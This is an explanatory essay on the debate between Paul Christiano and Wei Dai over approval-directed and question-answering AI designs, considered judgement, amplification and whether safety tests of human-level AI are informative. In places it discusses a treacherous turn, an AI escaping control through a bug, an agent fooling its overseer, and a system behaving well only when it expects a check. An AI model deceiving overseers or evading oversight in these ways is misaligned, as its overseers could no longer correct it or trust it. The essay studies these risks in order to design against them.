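# Can a human-level AI serve an overseer smarter than itself, and how capable must it be before safety tests mean anything?

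## Background: a machine that does what its overseer would conclude

Most designs for an autonomous AI give the machine a goal and let it find the means. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a different arrangement, in which the machine predicts what a particular person would decide after careful thought, and then does that. This person is the machine's overseer. An overseer can also be a group or another AI system, as long as its judgement determines whether the machine acted well. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed several versions of the idea in the mid-2010s in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, doubted that anyone could test such a machine safely, and the two debated this at length on the forum LessWrong.

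### A box that answers questions

Christiano's *Safe AI from question-answering* gives the plainest version. It starts with a question-answerer, an AI that only takes questions and returns answers or probabilities. A simple program uses it to choose between two actions. The program asks which action the user would think best after considering the situation at great length, then takes the one the AI rates as more likely to be the user's choice. Two options at a time are enough, because a long series of two-way choices can spell out any message or plan.

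Suppose the machine runs a household and has to accept or refuse a plumber's quote. It makes the decision the householder would probably favour after learning everything relevant about the pipes, the prices and the plumber. It doesn't use a formula to weigh money against leaks.

If the box understands English, the programmers can pose the question in English. Christiano also considered a much harder case, in which the box can only assign probabilities to mathematical statements, so the programmers have to define "the user" and "considered at great length" mathematically. To define the user, they collect examples of how a real person responded to various inputs and specify a procedure for learning a model from those examples. The procedure may be far too slow to run, since it only serves as a definition. To define the long consideration, they specify a simple interactive environment in which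 the modelled user can think until they output a 0 or a 1. Before then, the user might grow smarter, found new branches of science or simulate a whole civilisation. The box has to predict the final digit without running any of this.

To make the scheme easier to analyse, Christiano assumed that the user ends by scoring two outcomes between 0 and 1, then picks one at random, with the difference in probability equal to the difference in score. If the outcomes score 0.8 and 0.6, the user picks the better one with probability 0.6 and the worse one with probability 0.4. Under that assumption, Christiano proved that another AI can do better by the user's considered standards only if it also gives better answers to some set of questions.

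The scheme requires the box to be human-level, which Christiano defined as never giving an answer predictably worse than some reference human would give. In other words, there is no distribution over questions on which we would expect the human to guess right more often. A single blunder doesn't break this condition, but a whole class of questions on which the human reliably does better would. The condition covers every kind of question at once, but a real system can meet it for one kind and miss it for another. For example, a satnav matches a taxi driver at finding a route through a strange city but is far worse at telling whether a passenger wants to talk.

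### Why the overseer counts as superhuman

The user in this scheme is an ordinary person, but both sides of the dispute treat the overseer as well beyond human, because the judgement that counts is hypothetical. It is the conclusion the user would reach with far more time and help than any person has, usually called the user's considered judgement. For example, a patient who has to decide on an operation during a ten-minute appointment may say yes, but may say no after a month of reading the trials and questioning surgeons and former patients. The later answer is nearer to the patient's considered judgement.

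Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* defines the idea exactly. A person has a few days to answer a question Q using all the normal tools, including reasoning, programming, experiments and conversation. They can also consult an oracle that instantly returns their own considered judgement on any other question. The definition is deliberately circular. Suppose J is the function the oracle computes, and Rᴶ gives the person's answers when they are free to consult J. Then J reflects the person's considered judgement when J = Rᴶ, meaning that further thought with the oracle's help changes none of the answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer partly at random.

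Even a poor chess player's considered judgement about chess could be perfect. Asked whether White wins from a given position, the player lists White's legal moves and asks the oracle about the position each one leads to. Those questions break down in the same way until the board shows checkmate, which anyone who knows the rules can recognise. Messier questions also break down, though less cleanly. For example, the length of a flight depends on the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination, and the crew's competence depends on each of its members.

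Christiano did not assume that considered judgement is always good. A four-year-old with the same oracle would still have nothing sensible to say about political economy and would play chess badly. Christiano thought an adult is probably past some threshold, because an adult knows to ask how to approach a question before trying to answer it. But a cleverer being might see the adult as the adult sees the child. The equation J = Rᴶ also allows a worse possibility, an answer so corrupting that anyone who reads it goes on to give the same answer to every other question.

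A machine could approximate the oracle with a predictor that learns from a log of past questions and answers. In Christiano's sketch, the predictor handles 99 per cent of questions alone. In the other 1 per cent, the machine also sets a training question, the person spends the few days on it with the predictor standing in for the oracle, and the result goes into the log. Perfect predictions would be the person's considered judgement by definition, but if the predictions are only very good, the choice of training questions matters. Nearly all random strings are gibberish, so a predictor trained on random questions could score 99.999 per cent and still get every meaningful question wrong. Christiano proposed having the predictor generate training questions that resemble the ones people ask it.

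### Hugh and Arthur

*Approval directed agents* describes the version that gave the approach its best-known name. Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the machine Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that works this way is approval-directed. If a customer wants a refund without a receipt, a new shop assistant who behaves like Arthur does what the manager would endorse on reflection, while a goal-directed assistant does whatever would most raise the month's takings.

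Arthur acts only on what looks good both to Arthur and to Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. At chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would rate highest, which may not be the winning move. Christiano therefore needed the hypothetical Hugh to be much more capable than the real one. The hypothetical Hugh can have powerful computers, assistants, hindsight and more time than any real decision would justify. If Arthur makes billions of small choices each second about which lines of play to explore, the hypothetical Hugh can reflect on every one of them, and the whole system can end up much smarter than Hugh.

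Hugh gives ratings rather than a yes or no because Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh would say. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect the stakes, for example by giving 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to needless caution and 0 to a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but that is now lower than the expected rating for turning back, so Arthur turns back.

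The designer chooses how long the hypothetical Hugh thinks. The question-answering scheme lets him think for a very long time, while the sample question in *Approval directed agents* gives him a few hours. Christiano saw advantages in the shorter time. A person who thinks for very long, inside what is plainly a thought experiment, might stop caring about the real world or decide that it is a simulation. A few hours at a desk is closer to ordinary life and much easier to predict. But less time to think also makes Hugh a less capable overseer, so the capability gap (the difference in ability between an AI and its overseer) varies between versions of the proposal.

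Even a short deliberation can be powerful if the AI helps. Arthur could advise Hugh during the rating, help him design a better overseer, or oversee a more capable successor. The core of this idea, later named amplification, is to make a stronger overseer by combining a person with many copies of the current AI. An editor who cannot check a 300-page report overnight alone can do it with thirty assistants who each check ten pages and report their doubts. Christiano planned to start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale up both in parallel.

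### Where the dispute began

The argument started from Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), which discussed the plans of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI hoped to build what it called a Friendly AI, which Dai took to mean an AI that would take over the universe and lose as little as possible of the future's potential value. That is a much harder goal than keeping a particular AI from causing a disaster, which Dai called AI safety and treated as a separate problem. An AI in control of the universe would need correct answers in moral philosophy, the philosophy of mind, decision theory and much else, because it might act on its mistakes forever.

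Dai saw three ways for the AI's builders to handle philosophical problems. One was to build a normative AI, which would require them to solve every philosophical problem the AI might ever meet and code in the answers. One problem Dai mentions is what to make of agents that can be copied, so the builders would have to decide in advance, for example, whether a copy of a person has all the rights of the original. Dai thought nobody could foresee all the problems.

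A black-box metaphilosophical AI would get its answers from the minds of human philosophers, for instance by working out what they would conclude, though its builders could not explain how philosophers reach conclusions. (Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.) Dai put Christiano's work in this category, referring to indirect normativity, an earlier scheme from which the question-answering design descends. Dai objected partly because people struggle to debug what they do not understand. Dai also thought that such an AI would need superhuman power before it could do any philosophy at all, which would rule out a safe test.

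The builders of a white-box metaphilosophical AI would understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm, which the AI would run on the question about copies. Dai called this perhaps the most promising of the three approaches, though mainly because so few people had tried it, and saw little sign of progress. One commenter doubted that it was a separate option, arguing that an algorithm for philosophy would already have to contain human values. The commenter's reason was that philosophers reject certain conclusions in population ethics for conflicting with their values, not for breaking a rule of logic.

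In one of two exchanges under the post, Christiano disputed both the list of options and the urgency. He put the chance of a very rapid jump to superhuman AI below 10 per cent and expected the transition to take years at least, with time to experiment. He pointed out that people already reason about what they would want on reflection, so builders could check whether a modestly capable AI handled that idea sensibly, provided it was not deliberately deceptive. Dai answered that the complaint about testing applied only to black-box designs, and that the wider argument held even if the transition took years.

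The other exchange matters most here. It came later, probably in 2015, since Christiano wrote in it of a period "as long as 0-2015AD". He asked what Dai thought of his newer designs, which included the question-answerer and a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, here the overseer's scores. Christiano conceded that the question-answerer was hard to test, but defended the reinforcement learner. He also said he thought Dai's case depended on assuming a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and defects once defection would succeed. A bookkeeper makes a treacherous turn if he keeps flawless accounts for years, passing every audit, and then empties the safe in the week the firm gives him sole control of it.

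### Two questions and three views

Dai and Christiano were arguing about two questions. The first is whether the scheme can work when the answerer is only human-level and the overseer is far wiser. The second is how capable a system must be before a safety test is informative, meaning that the result should change our estimate of how a more capable version will behave. For example, an hour in an empty car park shows whether a learner driver can steer, but gives little evidence of how they will cope on a motorway. The two questions can have different answers, because a human-level machine might serve its overseer well even if testing it reveals nothing about its successor. Testing a machine too weak to be useful might also expose a flaw that its successor would share.

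Christiano thinks an AI with human-level ability or less can serve a much wiser overseer well enough to be useful, so builders can test the scheme at levels of ability they can contain. Dai initially argued that the AI must first predict people better than people can, so testers would learn nothing from a weak version and a strong one might escape them. A third view, which Dai also argued for later in the thread, is that good behaviour at a safe level of ability is poor evidence of good behaviour at a dangerous level, because added ability brings new errors and opportunities.

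## The case that human-level ability is enough

Christiano's case starts with a proof that, in the question-answering design, a machine whose box answers questions as well as a human serves its overseer at least as well as that human would, however wise the overseer is. He also argued that service of this quality is worth having, and he had a plan for improving on it.

### The design step by step

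The design assumes that the box is human-level on every set of questions and that its language can express anything mathematical notation can. Almost any useful box would meet the second condition. *Safe AI from question-answering* uses the worst case throughout, a box that only assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "this program prints 1". Christiano called this box a math intuition module.

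To find out from this box what the user would decide, the programmers combine their definitions of the user and the long deliberation into a single program. The program learns a model of the user from the examples, describes the machine's situation to the modelled user, lets them think and prints their final 0 or 1. The machine uses the box to estimate the probability that the program would print 1, without anyone ever running it, then takes action 1 if the probability is above one half and action 0 if it is below. People can also estimate a program's output without running it. For example, if a program simulates a billion tosses of a fair coin, we can be almost certain that it will report between 49 and 51 per cent heads. If the machine has a memory, the question put to the box also describes its contents, and the machine uses similar questions to decide what to remember next.

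Christiano had already used a hypothetical deliberation in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. The question-answering design gives users enough freedom, even to direct the machine to rewrite its own code, that the programmers don't have to settle any philosophical questions in advance.

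### The theorem and its proof

Let A be the machine just described, and let B be any other agent that could do the same job, such as another AI or a person. We judge both by expected utility, which here means the average score the user would give the results after deliberating. An answer is right if it matches the user's final choice. As before, the user chooses between two outcomes partly at random, and the difference in their probabilities of being chosen equals the difference in their scores.

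By the theorem, if B achieves higher expected utility than A, B is also right more often than A on some set of questions. We can find these questions by running B and picking at random from the decisions it faces.

To prove this, suppose the job involves n decisions. Let U(k) be the expected utility when B makes the first k decisions and A makes the rest. Then U(0) is the result of leaving everything to A, and U(n) is the result of leaving everything to B. We can write the difference between them as a sum of small steps:

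U(n) − U(0) = [U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(n) − U(n−1)]

This is a telescoping sum. Every middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain.

Each bracket compares two runs that differ only in who makes decision k, because B makes all the earlier decisions in both runs and A makes all the later ones. If A and B would choose the same action, the bracket is zero. If they would choose different actions, the bracket is the difference in score between the two outcomes. By the assumption about how the user picks, that is also the difference between the chance that the user picks B's action and the chance that the user picks A's. Averaging over the situations that B's earlier decisions might lead to, we get:

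U(k) − U(k−1) = P(B is right on decision k) − P(A is right on decision k)

If B does better overall, these differences add up to more than zero. So B must be right more often than A on a decision picked at random from the run, as the theorem claims.

For example, suppose A would handle a leaking pipe with an expected utility of 0.70, and B would make three of the decisions differently or the same, as follows:

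| Decision | Chance B is right | Chance A is right | Difference | U(k) after B makes this decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept the plumber's quote? | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2. Start the work on Tuesday? | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3. Repaint the wall afterwards? | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.04 | 0.76 |

B refuses the quote and A accepts it, and refusing leads to an outcome that the user scores 0.10 higher. Both start the work on Tuesday, so the second decision makes no difference. On the third, A's choice is better by 0.04. The differences add up to 0.06, which is B's advantage in expected utility (0.76 against 0.70). If we pick one of the three questions at random, B is 0.02 more likely than A to be right.

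### What the theorem guarantees

Now let B be the reference human. If B could achieve a higher expected utility than the machine, we could run B and collect questions that B would answer correctly more often than the machine. The first assumption rules out any such set of questions, so the machine serves the overseer at least as well as B would.

This result holds for any overseer, whether the user thinks for a day or a million years, because the proof only compares two guessers aiming at the same target. More thought may make the user's conclusion harder to guess, but it does so for both the human and the box.

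The theorem does not guarantee service that is better than human, or even good. Two tourists who bet on a cricket match without knowing the rules may guess equally well and both lose their money. Similarly, a human and a human-level machine might both be poor at working out what a far wiser overseer would want. Christiano had to show separately that human-level guesses are good enough to be useful.

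Expected utility is an average, so it also guarantees nothing about the worst case. Suppose a person would always score 0.70, while the machine scores 0.75 in 99 runs out of 100 and causes a catastrophe that scores 0 in the remaining run. The machine's average is 0.7425, so it beats the person. The user can reduce this problem by giving all ordinary outcomes scores close to 1, so that a small chance of catastrophe outweighs any ordinary gain. Even then, the machine only has to match a human's average, which includes the catastrophes that humans sometimes cause.

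Finally, the result depends on the user's deliberation being worth following. If the modelled user goes mad after a thousand years of thinking, the machine will still try to act on the user's conclusions.

### How strong the first assumption is

The first assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the box must match a person on every set of questions. The proof depends on the assumption holding for all of them.

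Christiano's machine builds every plan from a long series of two-way choices. Suppose a plan takes a million choices, and the machine's expected utility ends up 0.5 lower than the reference human's. On a choice picked at random from the human's run, the human's advantage would be 0.5 divided by a million, or one extra right answer in every two million questions. Nobody would notice that by checking a random sample, yet a loss of 0.5 is half of the whole scale and could come from a single terrible choice. The assumption of human-level ability excludes a box that fails this way, because the assumption also covers a set of questions made up only of the choices that matter. A box that only matches people on average might not meet it.

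In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano dealt with a similar weakness by training the predictor on the kinds of questions people actually ask. That doesn't work for the very long deliberation, because nobody can run it and record the result. The box would have to learn from other questions and apply what it learned to questions about the deliberation, which is like learning what a child wants for lunch and then predicting what the same child will want at sixty.

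Christiano listed this among the design's main problems. He also noted that many approaches to AI find strategies that succeed in practice, and may not produce systems that are good at questions with no observable answers. He thought that if the design failed, it would probably fail harmlessly, by not working. Still, these problems led him to look for designs that let the AI train on the same kind of problem it will later have to solve. Approval-directed agents fit this better, because a real person can spend a few hours rating an action and the AI can learn from the rating.

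### The innocuous policy

Dai doubted that an AI could satisfy a wiser overseer without a detailed model of how the overseer thinks. In the discussion under *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Christiano answered that even a relatively weak AI could find a simple policy that would earn the overseer's praise. Under this policy, the AI would avoid anything the user would find terrible, acquire resources, keep the user safe, and make sure the user stays in effective control of those resources.

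The policy works because it suits almost any set of values. For example, a trustee who manages a young orphan's inheritance can invest the money sensibly, keep the child safe and hand over control at the right time without knowing whether the child will grow up to be a violinist or a farmer. Whatever the child eventually wants, they will be in a good position to get it.

An AI would need some understanding of people to follow this policy, but perhaps not much. In *Act based agents*, an essay on Arbital, a former website about mathematics and AI safety, Christiano pointed out that an AI needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that the user would not approve of being killed. He used "act-based" for agents that attend to what the user wants them to do now, including approval-directed agents. He compared the right interpretation of a user's preferences to the centre of a huge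 crater. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will behave sensibly, for example by asking the user what to do and not manipulating them, and this behaviour will lead it towards the centre. For instance, an AI that misunderstands how a gardener wants the roses pruned, but knows to ask before cutting, will soon be corrected.

If the AI learns from rewards, its designers can also describe the policy to it directly. It then only has to learn that following such instructions earns praise. Christiano thought that keeping people around and consulting them would use few resources compared with everything else an advanced AI would do. He also thought that following the whole policy was not much harder than acquiring resources without any restrictions.

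Dai replied that acquiring resources involves many ethical choices. An AI that invents and sells new technologies might increase the risk of human extinction. One that trades might enrich one group at the expense of another, and one that extracts minerals has to decide how hard to bargain and how much to leave for later. It would also need to know how much the user cares about animal suffering. The AI could ask, but Dai thought the user probably wouldn't know the answers either, or at least shouldn't be confident in them.

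Christiano expected the number of such questions to be manageable. He guessed that if people were trying to serve his values with the policies available today, the answers to a dozen or so questions would let them achieve much more than 99 per cent of the possible value. He thought even a billion questions would not be a disaster, although answering them would become a significant human occupation. He also pointed out that the user already makes these choices, imperfectly, without the AI, so a helpful AI should improve them even if it can't make them perfect.

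I would separate two aims here.

Dai wanted an AI that could eventually answer philosophical questions correctly by itself, and the innocuous policy doesn't provide one. It leaves the questions open and gives the user more time and means to answer them. The policy is a convincing reply to the narrower worry that a weak AI could do nothing useful for a wise overseer, as long as the AI lands in the crater.

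Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was less sure that it would. Christiano wrote in a comment on Arbital that Yudkowsky's objection to the essay's optimism about robustness concerned the generalisations a machine would form when learning to predict people. If a machine concluded, for example, that people approve of whatever makes them smile, it might start outside the crater and have no reason to ask questions that would correct it.

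### Serving a superintelligent alien

A person can guess which answers an overseer would like by asking, "What would I think in their place?" This works because both have human minds and similar philosophical abilities. Dai also argued that an AI without those abilities would have to build a model of the overseer from scratch, which seemed a superhuman feat.

Christiano responded with a thought experiment in which a human takes the AI's place. Suppose you work for a superintelligent alien whose values and philosophical views are very different from yours, and you are trying to earn high ratings from it. You can't put yourself in its place, because you don't share its way of thinking, and you aren't clever enough to simulate it. How well will things go for the alien?

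Christiano thought that you could pursue the alien's values nearly as well as if they were your own. If the alien becomes upset whenever anyone moves a certain blue tank, you can leave the tank alone and ask before you touch anything similar, even if you never understand why the tank matters. You can also build the alien a power station, protect the alien from its enemies and let it decide how to use the electricity, all without understanding its moral philosophy.

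Dai largely accepted this, so the two came close to agreeing that a human-level agent can serve a much wiser overseer. Dai would probably follow the innocuous policy while no more intelligent than the alien. Dai thought the danger would come later, if the alien trusted its servant enough to make the servant smarter than the alien. Christiano replied that a slightly weaker or more closely watched version of the servant would probably notice a flaw before anyone could exploit it.

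The thought experiment assumes that you are trying to earn the alien's approval, so it tests whether a human-level agent could serve, not whether a particular AI would be motivated to. It also assumes that you have a lifetime of general knowledge about causes, tools and other minds. An AI that is human-level at every kind of question would have the equivalent, but a weaker one might not. The example therefore gives less support to Christiano's claim that his designs could also work with subhuman abilities.

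### Growing the overseer and the agent together

If a human-level agent only gave human-level service, people would have little reason to prefer it to a human assistant, except that it might be cheaper and faster. Christiano wanted the approach to keep working as AI improved. This requires the overseer to improve too, because the weaker of the agent and the overseer limits the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions.

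For example, suppose Arthur manages Hugh's taxes, and a complicated but legal arrangement would halve the bill. Arthur uses it only if he understands it and expects that Hugh would see its merits after long thought. If one of these conditions isn't met, improving the other won't help, even if Arthur becomes a genius or Hugh gets a thousand years to think.

According to *Approval directed agents*, this limit also makes mistakes less dangerous. If Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected, some of that intelligence goes unused, and Hugh can fix the problem by trial and error. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur acts half-heartedly, which Hugh will soon notice. A goal-directed machine with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to hide the problem.

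But a clever agent might also find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. The tax arrangement could be fraudulent in a way Hugh would never spot. Christiano proposed to prevent this by making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well. Arthur would then perform each reasoning step because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for ways to fool him. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was probably whether it is realistic to build such an agent.

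Amplification is meant to let the overseer keep up with the AI it judges by having each agent help to judge a slightly better successor. For example, a person might first check an AI's summaries of single letters. Once those summaries are reliable, the person can use many copies of that AI to check a new version's summary of a whole archive. Christiano thought this process would reach a good result if the early overseers approve of moving to more powerful overseers and can recognise real improvements.

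The overseer doesn't have to match the AI exactly. Christiano wrote on Arbital that users need to be "within striking distance" of their AI systems. It seemed fine to him for a person to take a few days to understand and evaluate a decision that an AI makes in a few seconds. People can also get help from other AI systems, or delegate the job to people they trust, such as the engineers at a technology company.

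The drawback of this dependence on the user is that act-based agents have only as much foresight as the people they serve. If none of an AI's overseers can see that a policy will cause a famine in thirty years, the AI has no reason to avoid that policy. Christiano wanted the arrangement to last at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote, by which time he expected all contemporary thinking about AI to be obsolete.

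### Consulting the human rarely

A person who needs days to evaluate one decision can't review every decision of a machine that makes thousands an hour. Christiano's solution, in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, was to have the machine consult a person very rarely and, the rest of the time, predict what they would have said.

Suppose a machine buys and sells assets for a pension fund. Before each trade, it flips a biased coin that has, say, a 0.001 per cent chance of coming up heads. If the coin comes up heads, the machine sends a person the relevant context and asks for their judgement. Otherwise it consults no one. In both cases, the machine predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. At a million trades a day, it would consult a person about ten times a day.

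The person's answer can arrive long after the trade, because the machine uses it to improve later predictions. The person can therefore take hours over a decision that the machine made in a fraction of a second. A committee could do the job instead, or in principle even a whole electorate. As long as the machine can't foresee how the coin will land, it can't behave well only when someone is going to check, so the predictions also apply to trades that nobody reviews.

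The arrangement is useful when people can't write down everything they care about. A simple rule might be to buy any asset the machine predicts will rise in price. But a government might be about to freeze the asset, or the purchase might be unethical or cause a legal dispute. The machine can predict that a person would object, even if nobody thought to include these cases in the rule.

The designers can't reduce the probability that a person steps in to zero, because people need practice and the machine needs data. A person who steps in once a century may forget what to do, though one person can stay in practice by overseeing thousands of machines. A sophisticated AI could learn a lot from other evidence. If it hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict that they would object to a plan that involves dropping the boxes. A weak AI might need to consult people regularly,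 although many similar machines could share the answers and split the cost. Dai doubted that this kind of oversight would be as cheap as Christiano hoped.

The dispute about human-level ability depends mostly on how good the predictions have to be. Christiano argued that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, so good enough predictors will certainly exist by the time AI is broadly human-level. This is plausible if "good enough" means as good as a human deputy. A deputy who knows a manager well can run an office for a week, but will sometimes get the manager's wishes wrong. A machine with a human-level predictor would make similar mistakes, and Christiano accepted that a weak predictor might make errors that a real overseer would catch.

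He also suggested that developers check this by recording the circumstances of real decisions, having people deliberate about them at length, and seeing whether an AI or a human predicts their conclusions better. The AI might do better in some situations, especially if the human has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. This test works for deliberations of a few hours or days, but it can't show how well an AI predicts the conclusions of the very long deliberation in the question-answering design.

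Christiano argued that with a strong predictor, any failure must come either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that a human overseer would have made anyway. Yudkowsky (2015) answered a similar claim by agreeing only "so long as nothing goes wrong". One difference from having a person really in the loop is that the person whom the machine consults about the hundredth question has not seen the previous 99. Suppose the pension fund's machine buys 1 per cent of a company's shares on each of sixty occasions. Each purchase may look reasonable alone, but someone who had approved them all would notice that the fund was taking over the company. The machine can reduce this problem by including its earlier actions in the context it sends, if it recognises which ones are relevant.

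Rare consultation also does nothing to make an unwilling machine cooperate. Christiano acknowledged that a flexible autonomous system that wanted to avoid human oversight would have many opportunities to do so, whether people reviewed every decision or one in a hundred thousand. Its designers would have to make this impossible or, as he thought more likely, make sure the system had no motivation to try.

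## The case that useful tests need superhuman prediction

Christiano's plan is to consult people only rarely, so it depends on a predictor that can stand in for them the rest of the time. Dai thought that only a superhuman machine could do this, which would leave developers with no safe way to find out whether the design works.

### The dilemma

Dai put the problem to Christiano in the comments under *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*. The argument has four premises:

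1. Christiano's designs work only if the AI can accurately predict its overseer's considered judgements.
2. Building a model of a person that is accurate enough for this, from sensor data and a record of past answers, is a superhuman feat.
3. An AI that can't do it gives answers so poor that testers learn nothing about how safe it will eventually be.
4. An AI that can do it has so much computing power that a bug might let it escape human control before anyone can fix the bug.

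If all four are true, no level of ability allows a test that is both safe and informative. Engineers would have the same problem testing a dam if they could only leave the reservoir almost empty, which would show nothing about the dam's strength, or fill it to the brim, which might flood the town below.

Dai also warned in the original post that a black-box AI would become powerful before it became good at philosophy, and saw no clear reason why it wouldn't cause a disaster in the meantime.

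The dilemma holds only if there is no level of ability between useless and uncontrollable. If useful predictions start at human level and an AI needs far more than that to escape, testers can work in between. Much therefore depends on Christiano's claim that human-level ability, or even less, is enough for useful predictions. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps already finds routes better than a person can, without modelling an overseer. This shows that a weak system can be useful, but tests of a useful system aren't always informative, since a thousand good routes are no evidence of how the same software would decide whether a patient should have an operation.

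One commenter under Dai's post suggested avoiding the problem with whole brain emulation, the running of a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. People would develop the emulations, test them in the usual way and put a team of emulated researchers inside a program. The AI would do no philosophy itself and would only have to care about what the program outputs. Its builders could test for this using simpler programs that they fully understand.

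Dai first replied that the AI would need superhuman power just to acquire enough computers to run the emulations, so nobody could safely check whether the answers were sane. When the commenter explained that humans would develop the emulations, Dai accepted that this differed from Christiano's idea. Dai still doubted the timing, because brain-inspired AI or crude emulations would probably arrive before accurate ones. So the dilemma is mainly a problem for designs in which the AI must build its own model of the person.

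### The advantage of a similar mind

Dai defended the second premise by comparing an AI with a human assistant. If a manager asks whether a letter of condolence is too formal, the assistant can read it, notice how they would feel if they received it, and assume the manager would feel much the same. The assistant doesn't need a theory of grief or a model of the manager's brain.

The same shortcut works for philosophy, but only for someone with philosophical abilities like the overseer's. An AI without them would be like someone deaf from birth trying to predict which of two new symphonies a conductor will prefer. A hearing person could just listen to both, while the deaf person would have to study the scores and the conductor's past reviews.

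Christiano recalled Dai's earlier objection that the question-answerer might not realise that what people say is good evidence of what the overseer would finally decide. For example, if the user says at breakfast that they hate debt, this helps the question-answerer only if it infers that the modelled user resembles the real one. Dai had doubted that anyone could easily teach it this. Christiano disagreed, and thought the objection couldn't apply to a reinforcement learner, which can discover that doing what people say earns praise.

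The comparison with a human assistant is most convincing for an AI that starts with no knowledge of people. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and researchers can measure how well the models predict people. But writers often leave out the intuitions behind their conclusions, so a model still has to infer those intuitions.

### Why philosophy is the hardest case

The ethical choices that Dai saw in acquiring resources, such as how much of a mineral to leave for later, are especially hard to test. An AI's prediction of a delivery time can soon be checked against the actual time, but a conclusion in ethics has no such check.

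Dai also gave an example in which the AI's own methods raise the question. Suppose the fastest way to do a job is to create many smaller AIs that learn from rewards and penalties. If a penalty is morally bad for the AI that receives it, this could be an ethical disaster. An overseer who isn't sure whether penalties are bad in this way would want the main AI to use a slower method.

Dai couldn't see how testers could check whether a black-box design would eventually answer such questions correctly by itself, unless they gave it enough power to escape. As long as the AI asks its overseer about everything, testers only learn how well it asks. A medical student who refers every patient to a consultant may never make a mistake, but nobody finds out whether the student can diagnose an illness.

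Christiano didn't think predicting people's moral judgements was radically harder than, say, predicting how they negotiate. He expected an AI to generalise from each answer to many other cases. This is a good reason to think an AI could learn what people would say about an ethical question. But Dai also wanted the answer to be correct, which is harder to check.

### A white-box algorithm for philosophy

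Dai's alternative was to write an algorithm for doing philosophy. The builders would first run it with very little computing power and check its output. They would then add power slowly, fixing bugs and checking whether the output improved. At each stage they would know that the AI had too little computing power to vastly outsmart them.

This would avoid the dilemma because the AI could start without first modelling anyone. A chess program that looks two moves ahead plays badly, but it uses the same method as one that looks ten moves ahead, so its programmers can find many of the stronger program's bugs by testing the weaker one. Dai hoped a philosophical algorithm would also produce weak but recognisable philosophy at low power.

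Nobody has such an algorithm. One commenter thought the closest thing was a set of ideas in Yudkowsky's early work *Creating Friendly AI*, which Dai found largely impenetrable. Another suggested working out what each human learning mechanism evolved to do and building mechanisms that make similar inferences. The plan also relies on people recognising good philosophy. A persuasive essay with a subtle mistake might look like an improvement, especially once the algorithm writes better than its testers. The builders of a white-box AI could at least check the method as well as the conclusions.

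Christiano questioned whether the algorithm had to be written by hand. If a simple algorithm can do weak philosophy, a reinforcement learner could find and use it, and people would reward the learner for the answers. If the builders understand something about philosophy that the AI can't pick up from talking to them, they could teach it to the AI. He thought teaching the AI would be no harder than writing the algorithm, though perhaps not much easier.

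Dai replied that the builders couldn't tell whether the AI had learned philosophy or a subtly wrong version of it. Similarly, a child who gets forty long divisions right may still have a method that fails whenever the answer contains a zero. A teacher who knows the correct method can look for that mistake, but nobody has a correct method for philosophy to compare with the AI's. If the builders did have one, Dai thought it would be safer to build it in and debug it directly than to have an AI learn it and then search the AI's internals for errors. Dai was willing to call even that search white-box, because it involves looking inside the AI.

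This is a good argument for understanding philosophy better, but it doesn't show that anyone can write the algorithm. Christiano later said that if people are better at building learners than at coding philosophy by hand, and their learners can't do philosophy, they won't be able to build any AI that can. He also said there were no arguments yet that any other kind of design could work. But he agreed that black-box designs don't bring people much closer to solving the philosophical problems, and compared them to a way of enhancing human thinking.

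### What nobody could test

Christiano conceded that the question-answering version was hard to test. He noted in *Safe AI from question-answering* that nobody can run the user's long deliberation, so nobody can check whether its definition is reasonable.

The builders also can't look up the right answer to check the box's predictions. Suppose the box gives a probability of 0.9 that the user would accept a plumber's quote after the long deliberation. If the user later regrets accepting it, the builders can't tell whether the box predicted badly, the box correctly predicted the conclusion of a deliberation that went wrong, or the user's regret is mistaken.

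Christiano still thought success was more likely than a malignant failure. But the lack of answers also meant the box didn't have the right training data, so he turned to reinforcement learning.

### Learning from scores

*Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* describes the kind of learner he had in mind. The learner goes through a series of episodes. In each one, it interacts with an unfamiliar environment and then receives a reward, which is a number. It tries to make the total reward as high as possible. Christiano measured its ability by its regret, which compares it with some fixed way of behaving, X:

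regret = total reward from using X in every episode − total reward the learner receives

If X is the behaviour of a particular human, a learner with low regret on every possible series of episodes is human-level. Suppose the human would average 0.80 over a thousand episodes, for a total of 800. The learner averages 0.20 over the first 50 episodes, while it is still learning, then matches the human over the other 950. Its total is 10 + 760 = 770, so its regret is 30.

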